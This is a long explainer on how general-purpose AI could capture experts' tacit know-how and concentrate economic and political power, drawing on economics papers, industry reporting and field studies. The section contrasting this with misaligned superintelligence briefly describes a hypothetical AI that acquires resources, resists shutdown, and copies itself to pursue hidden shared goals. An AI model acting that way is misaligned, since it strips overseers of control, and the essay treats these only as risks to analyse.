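# How General-Purpose AI Could Concentrate Expert Know-How and Power

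## What is the concern, and how does it differ from fear of a misaligned superintelligence?

Know-how is the ability to do a task well, including judgement that its holder may be unable to put into words. Nurses, tax advisers and machine fitters earn their living by it. Until recently it was spread across millions of people, because much of it was hard to write down and each expert could work in only one place at a time. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, reduce both limits. They can learn much of what experts know from recorded examples, and their owners can run as many copies as they have computers for. Economists and AI researchers have therefore begun to ask who will hold power once know-how can be separated from the people who developed it. The concern is that a few companies or governments will end up with much more economic and political power,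 and working people with much less. This could happen over years of ordinary commerce, even if no AI system ever pursued goals of its own.

### The basic terms

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before the monitor shows any change, and a machine fitter may hear that a bearing is about to fail. Neither could give a full rule for doing so. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this as knowing more than one can tell. Codified knowledge, such as a tax table, a dosage chart or a fitter's manual, is knowledge that people can store, copy and pass on without the person who first held it. People usually need both kinds. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that instructions are never complete, so readers need tacit knowledge to apply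 them to a real case. For example, people still pay tax advisers even though anyone can look up the tax code.

Tacit knowledge gives its holders a certain standing because others can't use it without taking up the holders' time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) builds an economic model on this fact, in which each person has one unit of time. Less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to a specialist, and firms organize themselves around the specialist's scarce hours. The stakes are large because, according to official figures cited in the paper, more than 100 million Americans had cognitive or knowledge-based jobs at the end of 2024.

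A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each. The same model can explain a tax form, summarise a nurse's handover notes and draft a maintenance schedule. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. Older software could automate only work that somebody had reduced to rules, but general-purpose models learn from examples and so pick up patterns that nobody has spelled out. As Ide and Talamàs describe it, this puts something like tacit knowledge into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, where machines can copy it although people cannot read it. Their account covers only cognitive work, so it includes the fitter's diagnosis of a fault but not the repair, which would require better robots.

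Economists call a thing non-rival if many people can use it at once without using it up. A rule for depreciating a delivery van is non-rival, but the time of an adviser who knows when to apply it is not. A thing is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it. A hospital cannot stop a nurse who leaves from using what she learned there, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off any customer. Know-how in such a model is both non-rival and excludable, so it can serve every tax office in a country at once for the price of the computing, and the owner can still charge each office for access. A developer loses most of this ability to exclude people when it releases an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

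Economic power here means the ability to set the terms on which other people work, buy and sell. It includes decision rights, the authority to decide how people use an asset or spend their working day. Political power means the ability to make or shape the rules that bind a whole society. Neither is the same as intelligence. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to work together, and remarks that physicists do not run the world. If he is right, copying expertise does not automatically shift power, but it does when it changes who depends on whom.

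### The argument in six claims

The path from know-how to power runs through six claims:

1. Developers can capture much of what experts know, tacit parts included, in AI models.
2. They or their customers can fit that know-how cheaply to many workplaces, each with its own data, software and habits.
3. Authority over the work then moves from the people on the spot to whoever holds the captured know-how.
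4. Most of the gains go to a few firms and their owners.
5. Experts, and people training to become experts, lose bargaining power because employers need them less.
6. Those who have gained economic power turn it into political power, and those who have lost it are less able to resist.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) comes closest to setting out the whole sequence. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could gather the knowledge that people hold locally. The paper replies that AI makes such knowledge alienable, meaning that it can be separated from its holder and transferred. A café manager who quit used to take with her what she had learned about her neighbourhood's tastes. Once a system has recorded that knowledge, head office can keep it and act on it. The paper therefore predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries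 and less autonomy for local managers, and it warns of weaker incentives to acquire skills and more political power at the centre. However, it assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and the pull towards the centre would be weaker with less capable systems.

Any of the six claims can hold while others fail. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepts that AI can make tacit knowledge transferable but disputes which way it will move. A café chain's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains for instance, and a franchisee who could get the same help from a model might not need the chain. Goldfarb also expects competition between models, and open models where regulators allow them, to limit what any developer can extract. In that case, capture and adaptation would succeed, but profits would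 still spread.

The effect on workers is uncertain for a different reason. In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, while AI that can also do the work by itself mainly benefits the most knowledgeable. Some workers gain in either case. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves think the political danger depends less on how centralised an economy is than on whether the people in charge of it answer to anyone.

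An argument with six steps can seem more probable than it is. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only about a quarter. However, the later claims could be true even if some of the earlier ones were false. If competition drove the price of AI tax advice down to the cost of running the AI, no firm would make unusual profits, but tax advisers would still lose their bargaining power. The sequence could also do serious harm even if it stopped before it affected politics.

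### How the concern differs from fear of a misaligned superintelligence

A misaligned superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than people at nearly everything and pursues goals its makers did not intend. The usual argument for worrying about one is that many open-ended goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach if the system is switched off. A capable system with almost any such goal would therefore have reason to acquire resources and resist shutdown. If it succeeded, people could permanently lose control of their future, and possibly be killed.

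In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse is when people deliberately do harm with AI, and misalignment is when AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Systemic risks arise as AI becomes part of larger social, economic and political systems. Grey and Segerie class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, which can happen without any AI system behaving badly. They add that real cases will often mix the categories. For example, a general who used AI to stage a coup would concentrate power through misuse.

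| | Concentrated know-how | Misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Companies, governments and customers, mostly following ordinary incentives | An AI system with goals of its own |
| What goes wrong? | A few people gain control over work, income and perhaps government, and the rest lose their leverage | People lose control of the system and cannot get it back |
| How fast? | Over years or decades, possibly with no clear turning point | Possibly very fast, if AI systems rapidly build better successors |
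| Does obedient AI remove the danger? | No, and it could make it worse | Largely, since the danger comes from goals that people did not choose |
| What would help? | Competition, wider access and ownership, bargaining power for workers, checks on government | Alignment research, testing and monitoring, limits on building or releasing dangerous systems |

The deepest difference is in the row on obedience. If researchers solved alignment tomorrow and every AI system then did exactly what its lawful owner asked, the fear of a rogue system would be gone. But the company with the best tax model would still own it, and its competitors' advisers would still be losing clients. The company would also be free of a check that employers have always faced, because perfectly obedient software, unlike human staff, would never refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist.

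The contrast in speed is less firm. Some researchers describe a gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions as AI takes over the work inside them. That scenario has features of both columns.

### AI without a single superintelligent agent

The six claims do not depend on the kind of superintelligence writers often imagine, a single machine with one set of goals. Two lines of work help explain how AI could reshape society without such a machine.

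*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as an expanding range of services. For example, a first-rate translation system might need wide knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it doesn't need long-term plans to turn one text into another. Because these services include developing new services, the range can grow to cover nearly every task, including AI research, without any single system having goals for the world at large. The services can also include agents, which people build for particular jobs.

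Drexler also notes that a developer pooling the experience of N self-driving cars gathers it N times as fast as a single car could. The developer trains the system once, centrally, so many of the costs per car fall to 1/N. A human driver learns only from his own journeys and from what others tell him. By the same reasoning, a new tax service with a thousand clients would have trouble catching up with one that has a million. How much trouble would depend on how quickly extra experience stops improving the service.

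Drexler warns that advanced services could help people with bad intentions, and that one person's service may threaten another person's business or job. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes intelligence as a resource that provides the capacity to design, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. He has written less about who owns that resource. A reader's guide to his work, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists the future of economic concentration among the questions he leaves underexplored.

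Critics of the services view have mostly focused on efficiency. In the post *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expects a single general agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once someone can build it. Shah reasons that machine learning systems trained as a whole have tended to beat systems that engineers assemble from separate parts. Events have partly supported him, since one general-purpose model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, which weakens Drexler's picture of many distinct systems. But this doesn't reduce the worry about concentration, because a company whose single model supplies many services has some control over all of them.

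In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what others have learned. On this view, a job applicant who gets a chatbot's help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. The model summarises their efforts much as a market price summarises many facts about supply and demand, and both lose detail. The model tends to be least accurate in situations that were rare in its training data, which is one limit on how much know-how developers can capture.

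The comparison also shows a conflict of interest much older than AI. People who produce information want to be paid for it, while those who distribute it want to get it cheaply. Farrell and colleagues think that central ownership of the models intensifies this conflict and may let the owners take the benefits for themselves. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi observe that markets and bureaucracies also have no intentions, yet they swept away older ways of living and can look monstrous to the people they harm. That history is a good reason to take concentrated know-how seriously even if AI has no goals of its own.

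Their claim that large models are not agents has held up less well. Agents that pursue projects on their own are among the developments that shape Ide and Talamàs's analysis, and companies now use such agents routinely. But the argument about power doesn't depend on that claim, because an agent that faithfully carries out its owner's projects adds more to the owner's power than a very good library would.

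### Would loss of control come first?

Some people who fear a misaligned superintelligence think worrying about its owner gets the order of events wrong. They think whoever builds a superintelligence is much more likely to lose control of it, leaving no one in control, than to use it to rule.

Suppose an owner tells such a system to make his company the largest in the world. His instructions cannot cover every case, so the system has to judge which laws he would break and what he would be willing to destroy. Following his words literally may ruin things he cares about, while following his intentions requires an accurate picture of wishes that contradict one another, change with his mood, and may be altered by the system each time it talks to him. A developer who could make all this work for one man would have solved most of the alignment problem, and no developer has. So a person who tried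 to rule through such a system would most likely suffer the same disaster as everyone else, and alignment should come before arguments about who gets the benefits.

This is a serious objection to one scenario, in which a tycoon or dictator governs through a superintelligence. It ought to worry anyone who thinks that winning a race to build one would settle matters in their favour. But none of the six claims involves a superintelligence. They require models that do expert work well enough for employers to prefer them, and most expert work comes in limited pieces. A tax return, for example, has a client, a deadline and a body of law, so a system can complete one without guessing at anybody's deepest wishes. Power can begin to shift as soon as such systems are good and cheap. Patel expects change to come this way, as automated firms outcompete others by normal commercial means, and doubts that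 a single AI will outthink everyone.

A commenter on his essay objected that thousands of nearly identical copies, with a physicist's understanding of technology and a politician's feel for people, could pursue shared goals in ways that humans could not prevent and perhaps could not detect. The commenter may well be right about later systems, and Patel about earlier ones. Much therefore depends on timing. If superintelligence arrives within two or three years, wages and politics will have had little time to change, and the objection will remain mostly valid. If companies spend a decade using strong systems that they can still control, power could shift substantially before anyone faces a superintelligence.

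The two risks also affect each other. Grey and Segerie note that pressures in the wider system can worsen misalignment by encouraging companies to rush AI into use. Concentration could weaken oversight as well. Drexler puts much of his hope for safety in diverse, independent systems and outside testers that check one another, and an industry with two or three suppliers would have fewer of both. Employers who stop training experts may eventually have nobody who can tell when a model's work is subtly wrong. Drexler also concedes that advanced services would make it easier to build the dangerous general agents he would prefer to avoid, and he thinks somebody probably will build them unless others actively prevent it.

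Remedies can also conflict. If a government allowed only a handful of licensed companies to train the most capable models, it could monitor those companies more easily, but it would also concentrate the know-how in them. Open-weight release spreads know-how widely, but no one can recall a model after people have downloaded it. Goldfarb thinks wide access is likely if AI spreads as earlier computing technologies did, but warns that wide access could lower the barriers to cyberattacks and advanced weapons.

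## How does expert know-how pass from people into AI models?

Developers have five main ways of capturing what experts know, and each captures a different kind of know-how. They train models on published text and code, pay experts to write model answers, pay experts to write grading criteria, and collect files from real jobs. Some have also begun to record people at work.

### From published text to recordings of work

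A developer begins by training a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of books, websites, articles and code. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) explain in *Generative AI at Work* that a model trained on text where "yellow" often appears near "banana" learns that bananas are yellow, though nobody set out to teach it that. With enough text, a model learns tax law, drug interactions and the usual causes of bearing failure in the same way. Most of this knowledge is codified, but some is tacit, such as how to refuse someone a pay rise tactfully.

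But publications mostly contain finished work. The reader of an audit report doesn't see what the auditor checked and then dropped, and a nurse's hunch about a patient rarely gets into print.

Developers therefore pay experts to fill the gaps. In the simplest arrangement, an expert writes a task and an answer she would sign, and further training makes the model more likely to respond that way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has bought material like this through Handshake AI, a company that recruits people to produce training data. Digital Today, drawing on a Business Insider report of April 2026, says 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers work on one such programme, Project Stagecraft. Each freelancer invents a person with a job like their own, then writes a request that person might send to a colleague, with the background, reference material and expected result. The pay is at least $50 an hour, according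 to beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, and the occupations include animal husbandry and commercial flying.

Model answers written by an expert show what she puts first, what she leaves out and when she asks for more information. They are expensive because she has to do the job each time, and each shows only one good way to do it.

Grading criteria get round part of that problem, since people can often recognise good work more easily than they can produce it. Suppose a tax adviser writes criteria for advice to a client who is selling a flat. She gives 5 points for calculating the gain correctly, 3 for noticing that the client once lived there and may qualify for relief, and 2 for warning about the deadline. The model then writes many answers to the same question. A grader, often another AI model, checks each answer against each criterion and works out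 a score:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Here w is the number of points for a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer gets the gain and the deadline right but misses the relief, it scores (5 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. A method called reinforcement learning uses this score as a reward, adjusting the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of tasks.

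The adviser writes her criteria, known as a rubric, only once, but the developer can use them to grade any number of the model's attempts. The model may find a good answer that she would not have thought of. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts for AI developers, tells bankers in its standing advertisement, *Investment Banking Expert*, that their standards "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against".

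A rubric captures only as much of an expert's judgement about quality as she puts into words. Training pushes the model towards whatever is on the list and doesn't reward the rest. If the tax adviser forgot to ask for plain English, the model could learn to write advice that no client can follow. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) connects this with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by asking an expert only which of two answers is better. Her choice can convey taste that she couldn't explain, although a single choice carries very little information.

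Real work files are messier than invented exercises. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload work from their past or current jobs. They wanted the actual presentation or piece of code and the request that led to it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help contractors remove private and proprietary information. *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the aim as testing models on real tasks, while Outlook Business also mentions training.

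A request paired with the finished file shows how a worker dealt with vague instructions and missing numbers, and what the office regarded as good enough, but it doesn't show the steps in between. It is also unclear whose know-how is for sale, because a former employer may consider the file its own. Some employers may prefer to sell the files themselves. Mercor offers businesses a "new revenue stream" from the workflow data they already generate, with software that masks more than 60 categories of sensitive identifiers. The business collects the payment, although much of the know-how in the data is its employees'.

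Recordings come closest to showing the work as it happens. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began installing software on its US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that, according to a company spokesman, agents need real examples of how people use computers, including their choices from drop-down menus. Such recordings capture procedure, such as the order in which someone opens her files, the figure she checks twice and the point at which she hesitates. People do much of this without noticing and would leave it out of any written description. But the recording can't show why she hesitated, or what a colleague told her in person.

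Meta says it will not use the recordings in performance reviews and has safeguards for sensitive content. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees the project had completed a privacy review. Many were still worried, and asked in internal discussions how Meta would avoid collecting their health and financial information when the software could observe them in Gmail. Bosworth suggested that anyone concerned avoid personal email on a work computer, and said nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Meta excluded its European staff, who are protected by privacy and labour law.

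In the same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Meta had only just begun to collect the recordings, so they can't have replaced those people. But Bosworth had also described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, so the staff understandably connected the recordings with the layoffs.

### The market for expertise

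Mercor's revenue gives some idea of how much developers will pay for know-how they cannot get from published text. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the company's annualised gross revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million a year later, and to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Annualised figures multiply a recent month by twelve, so they overstate the past year's revenue when a company is growing this fast. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, and Sacra puts actual gross revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November 2026, twice its value 13 months earlier.

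The number of experts involved is harder to establish. Announcing the investment in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes that more than five million experts in the company's network are "getting paid" to train models. That figure makes more sense as a count of people who have signed up. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), published in August, reports that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That comes to roughly $130 each a day, or about an hour and a half of work at the $90 hourly average Mercor gave in November, so for most contractors this must be part-time or irregular work.

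Pay for people who train AI models varies widely. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys in October, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, from January 2026, mentions up to $250 for a dermatologist and up to $150 for a poet. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, published in September by the Swedish business site Dagens PS, reported that the average AI trainer earns about $31 an hour and that some data labellers say they have earned as little as €3.

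High pay for a few specialists shows that their know-how is still scarce, but that advantage may not last. Many contractors train AI because they have few alternatives. A video editor in Houston told Mint that she jokes about training AI to take her job. A motoring journalist took up the same work after losing a job he had held for more than 20 years.

### Evidence from 5,172 customer-support agents

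Spending on experts shows only that developers expect to capture know-how. The best-known evidence that they can comes from a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which followed 5,172 human customer-support agents at a large American business-software company. Most worked in the Philippines, answering technical questions from small American firms by text chat.

The company gave some of the agents an AI tool that read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents. An AI firm had trained the tool on past conversations labelled by outcome, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The firm also gave extra weight to chats by the best agents. Those agents had habits that are hard to write down as rules, such as when to ask another question and how to calm an angry customer, and the firm hoped the tool would learn them from examples.

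Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare each agent's change in performance after receiving it with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. Comparing changes matters because managers first gave the tool to agents who were already somewhat better than the rest. On average, the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 per cent, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The gain was roughly 30 per cent for the least skilled and least experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

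One would expect this pattern if the tool passed on what the best agents knew, since those agents had the least to learn from it. The text of the chats also fits this explanation. The researchers measured how close in meaning the conversations of high- and low-skilled agents were, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The score stayed at about 0.55 among agents without the tool and rose to 0.61 among those with it, and the less skilled agents changed their writing more. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", because customers may also have changed what they asked about.

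When software failures made the tool unavailable for a few minutes or hours, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they first received it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had often ignored them. Failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that some of the best agents' know-how had passed into the tool and that other agents had learned it from there.

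Part of the gain may have come from the tool's ability to find relevant documents quickly and to help agents write more idiomatic English, which its underlying model had learned from general text. The study therefore supports the claim about capture but doesn't measure how much of the 15 per cent gain came from the best agents. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI can improve an agent's dealings with customers without solving more of their problems. This may be because a helpful manner is easier to copy than the ability to diagnose a problem correctly. The experiment also found that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

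The tool was also primitive by current standards. The company introduced it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed, and it ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The results are therefore better evidence that this kind of transfer happens than of what today's models can learn.

The best agents supplied the most valuable examples and gained the least from the product. They also followed its suggestions more closely over time, although this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions will have fewer original solutions to learn from, and suggest that companies may need to reward people for the training data they produce.

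### The Codifier's Curse

Catalini and colleagues have a name for the position of those top agents. Experts suffer from the Codifier's Curse when using their know-how creates the data that lets a machine replace them. In the paper's economic model, the total stock of knowledge grows at this rate:

growth of knowledge = δ(A + K)(Tₙ + Tₘ) + βTₙ

A is public knowledge, such as scientific papers, and K is knowledge a firm can keep to itself, such as its records of unusual cases. Tₘ is the time people spend on work that someone has already measured and codified, and Tₙ is the time they spend on work that still needs human judgement. The first part of the sum describes ordinary research, which builds on existing knowledge with productivity δ.

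The curse comes from the second part, βTₙ, where β is the rate at which digital systems capture what experts do. Every time a radiologist corrects a model's reading of a scan, she leaves behind a labelled example, even if she never sells anything to a data company. Software like Meta's raises β because it records more of each working hour. The equation is an assumption about how capture works, so no one can use it to work out how fast a particular profession is losing its advantage.

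If experts can see this coming, they might be expected to refuse. Catalini and colleagues think they will not, because each faces something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose there are 1,000 specialists in customs law, and a developer needs the know-how of any 50 of them. It offers $30,000 to each one who sells. Once 50 have sold, employers can use the model for much of the work, and the pay of all 1,000 falls by $60,000 a year. One specialist's position at the end of the first year depends on what the others do:

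| Other specialists who sell | If she refuses | If she sells |
|---|---|---|
| 48 or fewer | No change | $30,000 better off |
| Exactly 49 | No change | $30,000 worse off |
| 50 or more | $60,000 worse off | $30,000 worse off |

Refusing is better only if exactly 49 others sell, because her decision then determines whether the developer gets enough specialists. She has little reason to expect that, since the developer needs only one specialist in twenty and can ask another if she refuses. Even if she counts ten years of lost pay, or $600,000, she should sell unless she thinks the chance that her decision will determine the outcome is above 5 per cent.

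Every specialist can reason this way, and as a group they end up much worse off. The developer pays $1.5 million once, while the specialists lose $60 million every year. Even the 50 who sold are $30,000 worse off by the end of the first year. To prevent this, 951 of the 1,000 would have to refuse, and keep refusing if the developer raised its offer.

The example depends on many people having much the same know-how and no way to bind one another to an agreement. An engineer who alone understands the controls of an old power station could set her own price. Pay might also fall by less than $60,000, or not at all, if cheaper advice brought in many more clients.

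Foody sees no threat. He told an interviewer that in ten years most jobs would consist largely of training AI, and that developers already want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. If know-how goes out of date quickly enough, experts will always have something new to sell. Mercor's growth is consistent with this, but Mercor would also grow if developers were working through a limited supply of hard problems and buying each only once. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, has reason to suspect the second explanation. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour.

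### What is hard to capture

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds. Relational knowledge is what people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because there is too much of it or because nobody asked. One example is a clinic receptionist's sense of which insurers will reject which forms. Grading criteria, work files and recordings are ways to collect this kind of knowledge, which has become much less of a barrier to passing know-how into AI models.

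Somatic knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as a fitter's feel for when a bolt is about to strip. A language model gets only descriptions of it, and recordings of someone's mouse movements don't capture any more of it.

Collective knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Physicists know whose results their colleagues currently trust, and tax advisers know what inspectors have begun to let pass. They learn much of this by talking to one another. A model trained on documents gets it late and in fragments, and a developer can't buy it from one member, because no member has all of it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, apply Collins's scheme to a computer memory system and find nothing in it that corresponds to collective knowledge. They conclude that human communities should keep deciding which AI results are worth pursuing. Two of them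 work for the company that sells the system, and a gap in one system doesn't prove that every model must have it. An AI agent that sat in on a firm's meetings and read its internal messages would pick up much of the talk that documents leave out.

In some fields, developers can now do without experts' know-how altogether. Chuma and colleagues describe a series of systems, from the Go-playing AlphaGo to the theorem-proving AlphaProof, in which a trained network proposes steps and an exact checker accepts or rejects the result. Training on the checker's output improves the network's ability to identify promising paths in ways nobody can state as rules. This ability resembles tacit knowledge, but much of it is knowledge no person ever had, so a boycott by mathematicians would do little to stop this kind of training.

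In July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three dimensions. A short calculation is enough to check the counterexample. Chuma and colleagues point out that such results are still hard to teach or extend, because no human has the understanding that normally comes from finding them. Most professional work has no exact check. No program can certify that a nurse was right to worry about a patient, so developers still need experts to say what good nursing looks like.

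Rare cases are difficult to learn because there may be too little data on them. In the customer-support study, 16 topics made up more than 90 per cent of chats, and the tool offered no suggestion when it had too few examples to learn from. It shortened chats by about 10 per cent on the most common topics, 14 per cent on moderately rare ones and 11 per cent on the rarest. Moderately rare topics benefited most because the tool had enough examples of them, while individual agents had too little experience with them.

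Catalini and colleagues expect this limit to recede, because an unusual case becomes ordinary training data once an expert has solved it and a system has recorded the solution. Their argument is convincing for cases that are rare in one place but common across a large market. A developer with data from thousands of hospitals, for example, will see more cases of a rare disease than any doctor does. The argument is less convincing for a situation with no precedent, such as the first week of a new tax. Even there, recent models are much better equipped than the GPT-3 tool, because they can read the new law and reason about it. Grechuk's problems are designed to be new to the models, but their novelty no longer prevents models from solving them.

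Many jobs also have no good test for AI models. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 AI benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to official lists of American occupations. The benchmarks cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 per cent. Coverage is uneven, with 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations included but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Models may still be able to do some jobs without a benchmark on the map, which leaves out developers' private tests and public tests that the best models have already mastered. But without some agreed test, a developer has trouble telling whether its training has worked, and a customer has little reason to believe that it has. Mercor sells such tests, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the gap.

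Models score unevenly across professions on the tests that exist. In November 2026 Mercor listed best results of 71.5 per cent on a set of accounting tasks, 48.3 per cent on engineering projects and 27.4 per cent on legal work. The legal test uses 1,749 tasks written by attorneys and grades finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts. Scores from different tests aren't strictly comparable, but models seem to have absorbed much more of what accountants do than of what lawyers do. In *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026), Mercor's other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, says that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on the systems, policies and unusual cases of a single business.

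## How does AI fit the same know-how to many different workplaces?

An AI model that can plan maintenance still lacks local details, such as the fact that the pump one workshop calls "Unit 4" appears on its invoices as "P-104". It needs adaptation, which means fitting a general system to one user's data, software, rules and habits. For decades, adaptation cost so much that only large organisations could buy custom software. AI agents now do a growing share of this work. The price of adaptation helps determine whether one supplier can serve a whole trade or each workplace ends up with its own system.

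### From consultants to agents

A hypothetical firm has twelve fitters who service industrial pumps. It keeps its jobs in a spreadsheet, its accounts in one program and its spare parts in another. Ten years ago, a consultant would have spent weeks asking the staff how they worked before anyone could install a planning system. Programmers would then have written connectors, which are small programs that pass data between systems not designed to work together. They would also have copied years of misspelt records into a new format, and come back whenever the accounting program changed. They could reuse little of this work for the next customer, whose programs and records were different. Large companies paid for it anyway, while small ones bought a standard package and changed how they worked to suit it, or kept using spreadsheets.

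An agent can now do much of the same work, in roughly this order:

1. It reads the spreadsheet, the structure of the databases and the programs' manuals, and works out which entries refer to the same pump.
2. It writes the connectors.
3. It converts the old records and lists the ones it could not match.
4. It runs last year's jobs through the new system and compares the results with the invoices the firm actually sent.
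5. It installs the system alongside the old one, so that staff can go back if something breaks.
6. When the accounting program changes, it reads the error messages, rewrites the connector and repeats the tests.

The last step never ends, so over the years it can cost more than all the others. An agent also can't find what nobody has recorded. If one client only lets fitters in on Fridays, and everyone at the firm knows this but nobody has written it down, somebody has to tell the agent so that it doesn't schedule a visit for another day.

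### What cheap adaptation does to a market

A simple formula gives the cost of serving n customers:

total cost = F + n·a

F is the cost of the shared core, which the supplier builds once, and a is the cost of adapting it for each customer. Adding customers lowers F per customer but does not reduce a.

Suppose a planning service is worth $50,000 to each small firm and its core costs $90 million. If the cost of adapting it to each firm, a, is $200,000, the supplier loses at least $150,000 on every small customer, so it sells only to big companies, for which the service is worth much more. If a falls to $5,000, the supplier can charge each small firm $50,000, put $45,000 of that towards the core, and break even at 2,000 customers. With 10,000 customers, its total cost is $140 million, or $14,000 per customer, so any price between $14,000 and $50,000 leaves both sides better off.

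Cheap adaptation thus lets one supplier bring its know-how to thousands of workplaces it could not have served before. It also favours large suppliers, which can spread the cost of the core over more customers. A rival with the same core but only 500 customers would have to recover $185,000 from each.

But customers can use agents too. The pump firm needs a product that suits its twelve fitters, not 10,000 businesses. If an agent can build and maintain one for $25,000, no supplier can charge the firm much more. If that cost drops to $10,000, the supplier can no longer recover its average cost of $14,000. It might keep selling for a while, since once it has paid for the core, any price above $5,000 is better than losing the sale, but no newcomer would spend $90 million to compete with it. Agents also make the core itself cheaper to write, so smaller suppliers can enter the market.

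AI can now produce a first version of some software cheaply. In May 2026, Google showed its Antigravity 2.0 product building a computer operating system for less than $1,000. Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* notes that the task would once have taken teams of engineers months. But few businesses would rely on a demonstration for work such as payroll, and much of the cost of real software comes after the first version.

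Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the core an agent could rebuild from a description. Agents are getting better at rebuilding code, but they can't rebuild records of how 10,000 pumps failed, a regulator's licence or a supplier's promise to pay for damage. A supplier can also spread the cost of testing over many customers, so spending $5 million to test its core comes to $500 for each of 10,000 customers. A firm that builds its own system has to do all the testing itself, and probably none of the twelve fitters is a software tester. Firms will probably make their own simple internal tools and keep buying systems that handle money, safety or pooled data.

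Whether workplaces buy software or build their own, most will use a frontier developer's model unless they run an open-weight one. A move from buying to building therefore threatens software companies more than frontier developers. The developers' prices depend on how hard they have to compete with one another.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

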